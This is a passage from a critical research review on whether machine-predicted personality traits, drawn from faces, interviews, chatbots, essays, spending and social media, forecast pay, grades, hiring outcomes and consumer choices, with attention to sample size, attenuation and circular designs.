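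Guenzel and colleagues compare their results for school rank with a meta-analysis of grades in higher education and a review of standardised test scores. In both older studies, conscientiousness is positively associated with performance and extraversion negatively associated with it. The associations with school rank have the same signs for male and female graduates. Agreeableness is positively associated with school rank for men and negatively for women. Its sign also differs between the two older studies, so either result would have matched one of them. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that the older studies may have had different proportions of men and women.

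For pay, the researchers compare only their results for men with older research, because most professionals were male in the period it covers. They use the job *performance* results from Barrick and Mount's 1991 meta-analysis, which had little data on salaries. They conclude that conscientiousness and extraversion are strongly positive throughout. But among men from the same school, the coefficient for conscientiousness is only .004, which is not significant and is less than a quarter of the one for extraversion. The same regression links neuroticism with slightly *higher* pay.

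Barrick and Mount report correlations for one trait at a time, whereas each coefficient in the MBA study holds the other four scores constant. The two kinds of figure can differ greatly when three of those scores correlate at around .7. The simple links can be recovered approximately from the coefficients and the correlations among the scores. With only graduation year controlled, men one standard deviation higher in predicted conscientiousness earned about 1% less, and the same was true of extraversion. These two traits had seemed to match Barrick and Mount's results best, but in this like-for-like comparison they have the wrong sign. Only agreeableness had a positive link, at about 3%.

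The results for women's pay growth do not fit the theory easily either. Guenzel and colleagues suggest interpreting the negative coefficient for conscientiousness in light of conscientious women's higher starting pay. This is reasonable, but it means that either a positive or a negative coefficient would have fitted the theory. Listing the expected signs before the analysis would have made the comparison much more informative.

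### Matching traits to jobs

The 2026 version adds the finding that people tended to enter occupations that value their predicted traits, and earned more when their traits fitted the occupation's demands. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers linked descriptions of what each job involves to personality and work styles, and the match helped explain pay differences within occupational categories. *Study Suggests AI Can Infer Career Trajectory From a Single Photo* also reports faster salary growth for well-matched people.

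Comparing a predicted trait's link to pay across occupations is a better test than measuring the average link. Good looks or a wealthy family might help people in almost any job, so they could easily produce a general pay advantage. They are less likely to make the same predicted trait raise pay in some occupations but not others, as a real match between personality and work should.

The result also agrees with a questionnaire study by Denissen and colleagues. Sue Frantz explains in *Your job matches your personality?* that experts on each occupation rated its ideal Big Five traits for the study. The experts' ratings did not depend on who held the jobs or what those workers earned.

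Pay is still estimated, so a higher wage within an occupation reflects things like a better-paying employer, a more expensive city or a more senior title. Employers may want salespeople who look outgoing and accountants who look careful. In that case, a match between face score and job would go with higher pay even if the model measured only appearance. People may also choose a picture that suits the job they already have. Directory photographs taken before the first job would rule out this last explanation. To separate personality from appearance, researchers would need questionnaire scores for the same students. They could then test whether a match on the face score still goes with higher pay among people whose questionnaire traits fit the job equally well.

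## Do traits predicted from interviews and applications forecast performance?

People interviewing for a job or applying to college know that someone will assess their answers, so they have a reason to present themselves well. But the assessor can ask questions that bring out a particular trait. The outcome measures can also be better than those in studies of photographs and tweets, because universities record grades and supervisors can rate people's work.

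### Training on interviewers' ratings or self-reports

For *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) collected mock video interviews from 1,073 people: 324 online workers and two student samples of 432 and 317. The questions differed between samples. One, for example, asked people to describe a time they had shown leadership. Interviews averaged between three and seven and a half minutes. Software measured what people said, how they sounded, and how they moved their face and head.

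At least three trained raters watched each recording and rated the speaker on a ten-item personality inventory. The researchers call the raters interviewers, although the participants recorded their answers alone. Most participants also completed a longer Big Five questionnaire. For each sample, the researchers trained one set of models to predict the interviewers' ratings and another to predict the self-reports, then applied both sets to the other two samples. Another 99 students took an interview twice, about two weeks apart on average.

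| Average over the five traits | Trained on self-reports | Trained on interviewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the training target, same sample | .12 | .40 |
| Agreement with the training target, other samples | .07 | .37 |
| Same model, two interviews with the same person | .46 | .50 |
| Models from different samples, two interviews with the same person | .08 | .35 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that training on self-reports worked poorly. Two models trained on different samples to predict the same self-reported trait gave almost unrelated scores to the same people, because they had mostly learned coincidences in their training data. Models trained on interviewers' ratings agreed much more closely on extraversion (.66) and conscientiousness (.53), but no more closely on emotional stability (.05).

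Hickman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the interviewers and the software could observe. As with strangers' impressions, both had only the same few minutes of behaviour to go on, while a questionnaire also covers thoughts and feelings that don't show on a video. The extraversion models, for instance, all relied on things an interviewer also notices, such as how much people said, how loudly and quickly they spoke, and how much their smile varied. This explanation is better than noise in the questionnaires, which can't account for the difference because the questionnaires were more reliable than the interviewers' ratings.

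The models trained on interviewers' ratings aren't necessarily better measures of how people see their own personalities. The interviewers' ratings correlated with self-reports at only .09 for conscientiousness and .33 for extraversion, with an average of .21. If a model's scores correlate with interviewers' ratings at .37 and have no other link to self-reports, they should correlate with self-reports at about .08, which is no better than the models trained on self-reports.

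### Grades and test scores

The two student samples reported their grades and their scores on the SAT and ACT, which US colleges use for admissions. Hickman and colleagues compared these outcomes only with predictions from the models trained on interviewers' ratings, because the other models agreed too poorly with their own training target. Their study shows that the choice of target affects how well a model agrees with it, but not which target gives better forecasts of performance.

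The table averages the published correlations over the two student samples. For the predicted traits, it uses only models trained on other samples.

| Trait and outcome | Questionnaire | Interviewers' ratings | Predicted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, college grades | .14 | .17 | .04 |
| Conscientiousness, high school grades | .24 | .10 | .13 |
| Conscientiousness, ACT | .10 | .20 | .17 |
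| Conscientiousness, SAT verbal | .03 | .18 | .15 |
| Openness, SAT verbal | .23 | .08 | .05 |
| Extraversion, high school grades | −.03 | .11 | .17 |
| Agreeableness, SAT maths | −.23 | −.20 | −.21 |

Hickman and colleagues expected conscientiousness to correlate with grades and openness with verbal test scores, as earlier research had found. Questionnaire scores showed this pattern, but the predicted traits mostly did not. Predicted conscientiousness was almost unrelated to college grades but did correlate with test scores. In this respect it resembled the interviewers' ratings much more than the questionnaire scores.

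One reason may be that all three conscientiousness models gave higher scores for longer answers and for a larger share of words over six letters. These features suggest an articulate speaker at least as much as an organised one. The interviewers may also have taken them as signs of conscientiousness, and the models would then have learned this from the interviewers.

The link between agreeableness and SAT maths scores is about equally strong by all three methods, which is the best evidence in the table that a predicted trait can relate to an outcome in the same way as the questionnaire trait. But the researchers did not control for sex, which may be related to both agreeableness and maths scores.

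In the larger student sample, adding the predicted traits to a regression that already included the questionnaire and the interviewers' ratings raised the variance explained in SAT maths scores from 18% to about 24%. For high school grades it rose from 12% to 14% or 15%, though adding five random numbers instead would have raised it by about one percentage point. The smaller sample showed no gains significant at the 5% level, and neither sample showed a significant gain for college grades.

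### A chatbot interview with better outcomes

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, obtained grades for 407 students from the university registrar and had peers rate how well the students had adjusted to college, so neither outcome depends on how the students described themselves. Students remember their grades fairly accurately, but official records are more accurate.

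The 407 students were among 1,444 undergraduates at a public university in the south-eastern United States. Each spent 20 to 30 minutes in a typed conversation with a chatbot and completed a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from what the students typed. In the test sample, predicted and questionnaire scores correlated at .48 on average, far above the .12 that Hickman and colleagues got from models trained on self-reports. Training on self-reports can evidently work with more people and more text.

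The predicted traits also correlated with one another at .35 on average, which the researchers considered relatively poor discriminant validity. Criterion validity was low, but in some analyses the predicted traits improved on predictions from the questionnaire alone. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues report in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* that the traits improved predictions of grades even after accounting for students' ACT scores.

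Attenuation would roughly account for the low criterion validity. If questionnaire conscientiousness correlates at .20 with grades, a predicted trait that correlates at .48 with the questionnaire score should correlate with grades at about .10. A study with a sample of 407 would detect a correlation that small only about half the time.

The gain over the questionnaire may seem harder to square with this, but it depends on something other than the size of the correlation. As before, let *a* be the agreement between predicted and questionnaire traits, and *b* the questionnaire's correlation with the outcome. Let *c* be the predicted trait's correlation with the outcome. Adding the predicted trait to a regression that already contains the questionnaire trait increases the variance explained by

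ΔR² = (c − ab)² / (1 − a²)

If the predicted trait is just the questionnaire trait plus unrelated error, *c* equals the attenuated value *ab* and the gain is zero, however strong the correlation with the outcome. There is a gain when *c* is above or below *ab*.

The table applies the formula to an agreement of .48.

| Questionnaire and outcome (*b*) | Predicted trait and outcome (*c*) | Variance explained by questionnaire | Gain from adding the predicted trait |
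|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | .10 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| .20 | .20 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| .05 | .12 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| .20 | .00 | 4.0% | 1.2% |

In the third row, both measures have low criterion validity, but the predicted trait still improves the prediction because the little it captures is mostly missing from the questionnaire. In the fourth row, the predicted trait improves the prediction even though it is unrelated to the outcome. This can happen if both measures partly reflect a habit of describing oneself favourably that has nothing to do with grades. Including the predicted trait in the regression then adjusts the questionnaire score for this habit, which makes the questionnaire a better predictor.

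With 407 people, one added score is significant if it increases the variance explained by about 0.9 percentage points. If researchers test five traits against two outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, they have up to a 40% chance of finding at least one significant gain when none exists. A gain "in some analyses" is therefore weaker evidence than a gain for a trait and outcome chosen in advance.

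### Chatbots for hiring

Job candidates have more reason to exaggerate their virtues than students in a study do, so Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) included real candidates in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*. Their 159 participants in Serbia and Montenegro were either candidates or professionals not being considered for a job. Everyone took a 50-item questionnaire and talked to a chatbot that asked one open question for each narrower part of a trait, such as sociability or assertiveness for extraversion. The researchers matched candidates with similar non-candidates to measure how much the hiring situation changed scores.

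The chatbot's scores agreed well with the questionnaire for extraversion and conscientiousness, but not for the other three traits. The chatbot's scores were also less affected by socially desirable responding, which means giving answers that make a good impression. This would be an advantage in hiring only for scores that also measure the trait, because scores that measure nothing can be unaffected too.

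The scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. With 159 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .22, which is larger than the typical correlation between a trait measured by questionnaire and a life outcome. If the true correlation were .10, the study would detect it only about one time in four. The result is evidence against a strong link, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

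The paper's title also says that the chatbot had "lower predictive validity" than the questionnaire. Establishing that difference requires an even larger sample. If the true correlations with the outcome were .20 for the questionnaire and .08 for the chatbot, and the two sets of scores correlated at .48, a study of 159 people would find a significant difference only about three times in ten.

### Scoring interviews with language models

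Sylvara and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 employed adults 15 questions from an existing job interview, three for each Big Five trait. Three people rated the typed answers on five-point scales that gave an example of behaviour for each score. The researchers tried to reproduce these ratings in two ways. They gave Llama 3.1, a language model released by Meta in 2024, the scales and instructions but no scored answers. They also used a smaller language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fitted a model to predict the human ratings from the embeddings of other people's answers.

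| Average correlation with | Llama 3.1, students | Llama 3.1, workers | Trained embeddings, students | Trained embeddings, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of the same answers | .68 | .73 | .55 | .66 |
| Questionnaire traits | .20 | .22 | .14 | .04 |

Llama reproduced the raters' judgements well without any examples, but neither method came close to the questionnaire. The answers may have contained too little information. People typed an average of 48 words per question, while people in an earlier Swiss study used 166 when they answered the same questions aloud.

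Participants rated their own task performance, helpfulness, misconduct at work, job satisfaction, well-being and stress. Conscientiousness measured by questionnaire correlated with self-rated task performance at .54 among students and .60 among workers, compared with .13 and .15 for Llama's conscientiousness scores. The questionnaire had an advantage because participants both answered it and rated their own performance. But human raters' conscientiousness scores predicted performance about as weakly as Llama's, at .15 and .09. A more capable language model might therefore match the raters more closely without predicting performance any better.

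Sylvara and colleagues call the gains over the questionnaire particularly promising. They report 20 significant gains in 120 tests, where about six would be expected by chance. Most were among the 88 workers, and none was for job performance. Some came from correlations in the wrong direction. Workers with high questionnaire agreeableness reported much less misconduct (−.64), as theory predicts, but those with high agreeableness scores from the embeddings reported slightly *more* (.11). If the embedding score were related to misconduct only through its overlap with the questionnaire score, the correlation would have been −.11. Because the observed correlation was so far from that, adding the embedding score increased the variance explained by five percentage points. The researchers count this as incremental validity, but it is not evidence that the score measures agreeableness.

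The preprint *Beyond Scales and Essays* reports that scores from a similar chatbot interview with 189 online participants improved the prediction of subjective health and perceived job performance beyond both a questionnaire and short written essays. Participants again rated their own performance, so supervisors' ratings would make a more convincing test.

In *Assessing Personality through a Chatbot-based Structured Interview*, Liu (2023) trained models on chatbot interviews with 1,043 employees, using either self-reports or interviewers' ratings as the target. Liu then applied the models to 74 managers whose supervisors had rated their performance, helpfulness and misconduct. As in the video interviews, training on interviewers' ratings gave better scores overall. But when the models used all of a person's answers together, neither target gave scores with meaningful criterion validity. When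 the models used only the answers to questions about the trait being scored, the scores for different traits were much more distinct, but criterion validity was still low. A sample of 74 can reliably detect only correlations of about .32 or more, so the study is a weak test of any link of realistic size.

### Does a language model need training?

In the comparison where zero-shot scoring did worst, Chawota and colleagues got the best agreement with self-reports from fine-tuned language models, which are trained further on answers that already have scores. In Sylvara and colleagues' study, by contrast, Llama without such training did better than the trained embeddings. The two results are compatible because Chawota and colleagues had a large sample to train on, whereas Sylvara and colleagues had only about 420 people, even with the Swiss interviews included, and trained a simpler kind of model.

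Chawota and colleagues also report some criterion validity, and every scoring method they tried showed some evidence of validity. Results depended on the questions as well as the model. Questions written to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones because people's answers contained more information about that trait. This fits Liu's finding that answers to trait-specific questions give more distinct scores, and suggests that a better model can't fully make up for a poor question.

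### College essays and graduation

In the largest study in this area, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) analysed applications that 309,594 students submitted to US colleges in 2008 and 2009. Each student had written up to 150 words about an activity or job. The outcome was whether the student earned a bachelor's degree within six years of enrolling, according to national records, and about 78% did.

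Lira and colleagues scored essays for seven qualities that colleges value: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and goal pursuit. They did not score the Big Five. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers marked whether each quality was present in 3,131 essays. The researchers fine-tuned one set of language models on the assistants' ratings and another on the officers', then used the models to score the remaining 306,463 essays.

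Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen graduate scores higher than a randomly chosen non-graduate. Random guessing gives .50. The seven qualities together reached .560 with the assistants' models and .576 with the officers'. If the scores follow bell curves, these figures correspond to correlations of about .09 and .11.

Of the qualities, prosocial purpose, as scored by the officers' model, predicted graduation best. A student with average scores had a 78% chance of graduating. An increase of one standard deviation in prosocial purpose was associated with an 82% chance, or 80% with test scores, family background and extracurricular activities held constant. The same increase in test scores was associated with an 84% chance. Six of the seven qualities in the officers' model still predicted graduation after these controls, so the essays add a little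 to the rest of the application.

Two research assistants who rated the same essay agreed far more than two admissions officers did (.69 compared with .28), and the models reproduced the assistants' ratings more closely. Yet the models trained on the officers' ratings predicted graduation at least as well. Lira and colleagues point out that greater reliability doesn't always bring greater validity. A consistent rater may apply a narrow rule, such as looking for the word "captain", while an experienced one may notice more but less consistently. The data can't show whether this happened, but the result is a reason not to choose a training target only because a model can imitate it.

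A model trained to imitate human ratings can also miss useful information. When Lira and colleagues trained a model on graduation itself, the AUC rose to .626, so the essays contain predictive information besides the seven qualities. A model trained this way might forecast better partly by identifying students from richer families. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues found in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (2021) that essay content in some 60,000 applications to the University of California was more closely related to income than SAT scores were. By contrast, scores for the seven qualities barely differed between demographic groups, except that women scored higher on prosocial purpose.

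However, the seven scores do not prove character. An essay about being team captain reflects an achievement as well as a disposition, and a language model can completely misread what someone wrote. One of the fine-tuned models gave "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" an extremely high score for prosocial purpose.

These applicants also wrote their essays long before they could ask a chatbot for help. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* examined 815 applicants to one medical school in 2023–24 and found no significant association between the estimated likelihood that a person wrote the essay and whether the applicant was interviewed or accepted. It did not test whether essays written with AI still predict graduation. If applicants learn what earns a high score from a model, the link between essays and graduation may weaken.

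### Comparing the results

The last column of the table gives the correlation that each sample has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Study | People with outcome data | Training target | Outcome | Link with outcome | Detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and colleagues | 161 and 270 students | Interviewers' ratings | College grades | .04 (conscientiousness) | .22 and .17 |
| Fan and colleagues | 407 students | Self-reports | Official grades, peer-rated adjustment | Low, with some gains over questionnaire | .14 |
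| Dukanovic and Krpan | 159 candidates and other professionals | Chatbot scores each part of a trait | Real-world outcomes | Not significant | .22 |
| Sylvara and colleagues | 130 students, 88 workers | None (Llama 3.1) | Self-rated task performance | .13 and .15 (conscientiousness) | .24 and .29 |
| Liu | 74 managers | Self-reports or interviewers' ratings | Supervisors' ratings | Almost none to low | .32 |
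| Lira and colleagues | 306,463 applicants | Assistants' or admissions officers' ratings | Graduation within six years | About .09 and .11 (seven qualities together) | .005 |

The clearest positive result comes from the only sample large enough to detect a weak link. A correlation of .10, about as strong as the link between graduation and traits inferred from college essays, would have been significant only about half the time in a sample the size of Fan and colleagues' and about one time in eight in one the size of Liu's. The null results from hiring are therefore compatible with either a link that strong or no link at all. An employer who wants to rely on such scores would need performance ratings for around 800 people to distinguish between the two.

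## Do predicted traits forecast brand preference and purchases?

Small samples were the main weakness of the hiring studies. Brand studies can more easily get large samples, because millions of people follow brands online or leave a record when they buy something. The harder problem is that the data used to predict someone's personality can include the same brand pages or purchases that the prediction is supposed to forecast.

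### Why personality might affect what people buy

According to self-congruity theory, which dates from the 1980s, people prefer products whose image fits how they see themselves. The theory depends on brands having something like a personality, which market researchers measure by asking consumers which human characteristics describe a brand. Jennifer Aaker's 1997 work on "brand personality" is the usual reference. On such scales, the US restaurant chain Cracker Barrel scores as "wholesome" and the cosmetics retailer Sephora as "contemporary", according to Arizona State University's *Social media text mining can predict a company's 'brand personality'* (2020).

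If consumers rate one car as exciting and another as dependable, the theory predicts that people who see themselves as adventurous will tend to prefer the first. A researcher who has ratings of both brands can make this prediction before looking at anyone's traits, and then test it.

*Using Personal Traits For Brand Preference Prediction* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier findings on personality and brand preference as limited and sometimes conflicting. A 1962 study found personality differences between owners of convertibles and owners of standard or compact cars. Later studies suggested that people prefer brands that resemble them, but one from 1994 found personality less useful for planning marketing. How well a purchase fits the buyer's personality may also affect how much they enjoy it. In a study of bank records, people whose purchases fitted their personality were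 more satisfied with their lives (Association for Psychological Science, *Spending That Fits Personality Can Boost Well-Being*).

### Predicting traits from spending

The size of the links between personality and spending is easiest to judge from a study that used spending to predict personality. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, used a year of bank and credit card records from 2,193 users of a British money-management app to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. They measured the share of each person's spending in each of 279 categories, so that the predictions would not simply reflect wealth, and added 34 groups of merchants, such as coffee shops.

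In tenfold cross-validation, predicted and questionnaire scores for the Big Five correlated at only .15 on average. The ten-item questionnaire was noisy, and correcting for this raised the figure to .21. As one would expect, extraverts spent more on dining and drinking, open people on flights and agreeable people on donations, while conscientious people put more into savings.

A correlation is the same in both directions, so these figures also limit how well the Big Five can predict spending. The model could combine hundreds of categories, and a single category, let alone a single brand, will usually correlate more weakly with a trait than the best combination. For a predicted trait with an agreement of .40, attenuation would reduce even a correlation of .15 to about .06.

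The model predicted narrower characteristics more accurately. Its predictions correlated at .33 with materialism, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I like a lot of luxury in my life". Materialism is partly an attitude to buying things, so a closer link with spending is expected. Across the seven characteristics in the study, the average correlation was .11 for predictions from age and gender alone, .19 for predictions from spending, and .20 for predictions from both. Age and gender predicted agreeableness better than spending did.

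Gladstone and colleagues suggest that spending reveals less about personality than Facebook activity does because people choose what to display on Facebook, whereas much of their spending goes on bills, groceries and other people. In *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues later also inferred traits from spending, using 1,306 bank customers and a wider set of spending measures.

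None of this shows that a trait predicted from spending can forecast spending. If a model rates people as extraverted because they eat out a lot, the people it rates as extraverted will naturally eat out a lot. A real test would predict the trait from purchases in one set of categories during one period, then check it against different purchases made later.

### Brand preference and tweets

Yang and colleagues avoided most of this overlap by predicting traits from tweets and asking people directly about 22 brands in six categories, from shampoo to luxury cars. One sample of 1,017 Americans answered questionnaires on the Big Five, five values and 12 needs, such as excitement and stability. For another 608 people, software estimated the same traits, plus 30 facets of the Big Five, from their tweets. It counted words in psychological categories, such as anxiety, so naming a brand would have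 had little direct effect on the scores.

The researchers first tried to predict whether each person liked, disliked or felt neutral about a brand, and then how people ranked competing brands. The table gives averages over all brands or categories for models that used only traits as predictors. The F-score combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. The row for random guessing is calculated here from the published counts of likes, dislikes and neutral responses for each brand.

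| Result | Questionnaire traits | Traits inferred from tweets |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for opinion of a brand (.50 is chance) | .556 | .528 |
| F-score for opinion of a brand | .475 | .502 |
| F-score, always guessing the commonest opinion | .396 | .444 |
| F-score, guessing at random in proportion to how common each opinion is | .43 | .47 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | .305 | .403 |
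| Same, giving everyone the average ranking | .193 | .060 |

The inferred traits had roughly half the questionnaire's small advantage over chance, with an AUC of .528 compared with .556. If scores are normally distributed and the groups are equal in size, these AUCs correspond to correlations of about .05 and .10. The difference is close to what attenuation would produce. Yang and colleagues conclude that inferred traits are a good substitute for questionnaires, but these figures support a more modest conclusion.

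The F-scores look better mainly because the researchers compared them with a weak baseline. A model that always guesses the most common opinion scores zero on the other two, so even random guessing beats it on average. The paper highlights a 68% improvement for Cadillac with inferred traits, but random guessing in the right proportions would have given an improvement of about 42%.

The ranking results are harder to explain. The correlation for inferred traits was .403, but traits that hardly predict whether someone likes a brand should not predict much about how that person ranks several brands. Yang and colleagues describe cross-validation for the first test but not for this one. If they tested the ranking models on the same people used to build them, overfitting would have inflated the correlation more for inferred traits, with 52 traits and only 608 people, than for questionnaires, with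 22 traits and 1,017 people. The two sets of results also come from different people, so even if they are sound, they cannot show that inferred traits do better than questionnaires.

There is also no comparison with a model using only demographic information, which would have shown how much the inferred traits added. This matters because women in the questionnaire sample were less likely than men to be fans of all three luxury car brands, and tweets reveal a good deal about gender and age.

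### Followers of BMW and Mercedes-Benz

Titov, Novikov and Mararitsa (2019), in *Full-scale Personality Prediction on VKontakte Social Network and its Applications*, compared people in the official BMW and Mercedes-Benz groups on VKontakte, a Russian social network. They had built two sets of models with data from users who took psychological tests. One set used profile information, such as relationship status and number of friends, and the other used the public pages a person followed. They averaged the predictions of the two sets to score the car fans on 17 scales: the Big Five, ten values and two measures of intelligence.

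The groups differed significantly on 15 of the 17 scales, at a stricter threshold than usual (*p* < .001). BMW followers stood out for valuing tradition and security, and Mercedes followers for being extraverted and valuing stimulation.

The researchers had not said which differences they expected, and the opposite result could also have seemed reasonable. Yang and colleagues suggest that someone who seeks excitement and enjoys luxury might like BMW. In their American questionnaire data, people who liked BMW scored lower than those who disliked it on conservation, a group of values that includes tradition and security. They also scored lower on hedonism once the other predictors were held constant. These results are compatible with the Russian ones, because the American data compare BMW's fans with people who dislike the brand, while the Russian data compare them with Mercedes fans. But they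 show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence when it comes after the result. Two of the three Russian researchers later co-wrote the 2021 review, which criticised such comparisons on this point.

Titov and colleagues plot the groups' median scores but don't report how many followers they scored or how much the groups' scores overlapped. With 10,000 followers of each brand, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would pass their significance threshold.

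The agreeableness results give a stronger reason for doubt. Among people held out for testing, the models based on followed pages agreed with questionnaires at up to .40 for conscientiousness and .32 for extraversion, but at no more than .04 for agreeableness. The profile models reached .12 for agreeableness. Predicted agreeableness still differed significantly between the two brands. A score that barely measures a trait can separate two groups if it picks up some other difference between them, so the significant differences on the other scales are not good evidence of personality differences either.

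This may be partly because all of these people follow a car brand's page, and half of the models use followed pages. The software placed each page in a 100-dimensional space, where pages with similar audiences are close together, and averaged the positions of the pages each person followed. The BMW page therefore pulls every BMW follower's average in the same direction, as do any other pages popular with BMW fans. The researchers don't mention removing the two brands' pages before scoring.

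Followers are also not necessarily buyers. Someone may join a luxury car group because they own the car, hope to own one or just enjoy the pictures. Comparing registered owners, as in the 1962 comparison, would come closer to testing what people buy.

### When Likes include the brand

The same circularity affects any trait predicted from Facebook Likes, including those in Youyou and colleagues' study. Such a score is, in the simplest case, a weighted sum of Likes:

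P = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Each L is 1 if the person Liked a page and 0 otherwise, and each *w* is the weight that the model learned for that page. Suppose that L₁ is the Like for Hello Kitty. Its covariance with the predicted trait is

cov(P, L₁) = w₁ var(L₁) + w₂ cov(L₂, L₁) + … + wₖ cov(Lₖ, L₁)

The first term exists only because the Like is part of the score. The model gives Hello Kitty a positive weight for openness because its fans in the training data scored high on the questionnaire, so it rates new fans as more open. A researcher who then finds that Hello Kitty fans have high predicted openness has only recovered that weight.

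The effect can be as large as the real correlations researchers are looking for. If a score gives equal influence to 100 uncorrelated Likes, each Like correlates with the score at .10, even if the score has nothing to do with personality. By comparison, attenuation typically reduces a real correlation of .20 to .08.

Removing the brand's own Like before computing the score eliminates the first term. The remaining terms are harder to deal with because people who Like one cosmetics brand tend to Like others. Excluding the whole product category would be safer, though general interests can still connect the remaining Likes with the brand.

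Kulkarni and colleagues derived their language factors from Facebook posts and used Likes only as outcomes. They grouped the 10,000 most popular Likes into 20 broad clusters, such as metal bands. The language factors often predicted Likes better than the Big Five questionnaire did. People who scored high on one factor, associated with a rich vocabulary, tended to Like the Dalai Lama and TED talks, while low scorers tended to Like the film *Finding Dory*. This design avoids direct overlap between predictors and outcomes, but fans also write about the things they like, and both posts and Likes reflect age.

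### Word of mouth and actual purchases

Purchases are a better outcome measure than Likes or stated preferences. Adamopoulos, Ghose and Todri (2018), in *Estimating the Impact of User Personality Traits on Electronic Word-of-Mouth*, studied American Express's sale of products through Twitter. They inferred users' personalities from text and looked at whether people bought something after someone they followed had posted about a purchase.

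*The Impact of User Personality Traits on Word of Mouth* reports that people were 47.58% more likely to buy after a message from someone with a similar personality than after one from someone with a dissimilar personality. A message from an extravert to an introvert raised the likelihood of a purchase by 71.28%. These increases are relative, so if one person in 1,000 would have bought anyway, a 71.28% increase would make it about 1.7 in 1,000.

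Similar people may buy the same things without influencing each other, and the first figure alone can't rule this out because it compares only people who were exposed to a message. The researchers could check because a message's layout determined whether all of a sender's followers could see it or only some. Among followers who could not see the message, those who resembled the sender in agreeableness bought at a rate about 45% higher than those who didn't. Visibility weakened this link. For extraversion, similarity mattered more when the message was visible, which is better evidence of influence.

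The results held up when the researchers controlled for users' shared interests and positions in the network. But they show more about similarity than about personality. Two people who write alike will get similar predicted traits whether or not the scores measure personality, and people may pay more attention to messages from someone who sounds like them.

### Response to advertising

Responding to an advertisement is different from preferring a brand. A lively advertisement may persuade an extravert to buy a shampoo that introverts like just as much. Some people may also click on nearly everything.

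In *Making Use of Derived Personality*, Chen, Haber and colleagues (2015) tested a single advertisement for an unknown travel service they had created. They predicted in advance that people high in openness would be more willing to try the service and that people high in neuroticism would be less trusting. In a survey of 113 people, the stated likelihood of clicking correlated at .27 with openness and −.37 with neuroticism, both measured by questionnaire.

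The researchers then sent the advertisement to 5,917 Twitter users who had said they were about to visit New York. Software estimated the users' traits from their past tweets, using weights from an earlier study of bloggers. Predicted openness and neuroticism correlated at −.66, compared with −.22 when measured by questionnaire, so the researchers could not separate their effects and combined them into one index, roughly openness minus neuroticism.

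The index correlated at about .10 with clicking or following the account. In the larger phase of the study, 6.8% of all users clicked, compared with 11.3% of the 10% with the highest index. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the index's weights did not come from the clicks. The association persisted after controls for account age, activity, popularity and interest in the topic, though not for the user's age or gender.

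Judging by the survey figures, the same index built from questionnaires would correlate at about .41 with the stated likelihood of clicking. If people click as they say they will, a correlation of only .25 between the two indexes would be enough to produce the .10. This is some of the best evidence that predicted traits can forecast a choice, but it supports the combined index, not either trait separately. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to general curiosity and a lack of scepticism rather than to interest in a particular brand.

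In 2017, Matz and colleagues published field experiments on Facebook that tested whether advertisements work better when they match the audience's predicted extraversion or openness. The experiments involved over 3.5 million people, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*. According to Titov and colleagues, the main result was that matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

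Such gains can be valuable to an advertiser even when the correlation between matching and buying is tiny. If matching raised purchases from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 people, that correlation would be about .002.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertising platform is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. If frequent shoppers click on the lively version, the platform will show them that version more often, and sales will rise for reasons unrelated to personality.

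The platform's choice of who sees each advertisement can distort some comparisons more than others. Suppose extraverts and introverts each see both a lively and a quiet advertisement. Each advertisement matches one audience and not the other, so if the platform finds better customers for the lively one in both audiences, that advantage largely cancels out. Matching would falsely appear to help if the platform found better customers for the lively advertisement among extraverts and for the quiet one among introverts. If a study instead compares a personalised advertisement with an ordinary one within a single audience, an advantage for either one would not cancel out.

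Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their effects. The cancelling argument makes this plausible for the matched and mismatched comparisons, but only random assignment of individuals would settle the question.

*Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* suggests that the experiment also offers an indirect check on the quality of the predicted traits. This check would be weak even with perfect randomisation. If a model infers extraversion from an interest in parties, the people it selects may respond to an advertisement showing a party because they like parties, whether or not they are extraverts.

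Newer experiments with personalised advertisements have mostly not tested whether predicted traits forecast brand preference or purchases. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an AI-written advertisement aimed at extraverts, but this was a stated price, not a purchase. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used a language model to classify the advertisements, but measured participants' openness by questionnaire.

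## Do predicted traits forecast major life decisions?

People make major life decisions, such as founding a company, leaving a job or choosing a partner, far less often than they buy things. These decisions also change what people write about, whom they write to and how they feel. If a model estimates personality from posts written after such a decision, the decision may have shaped the estimate.

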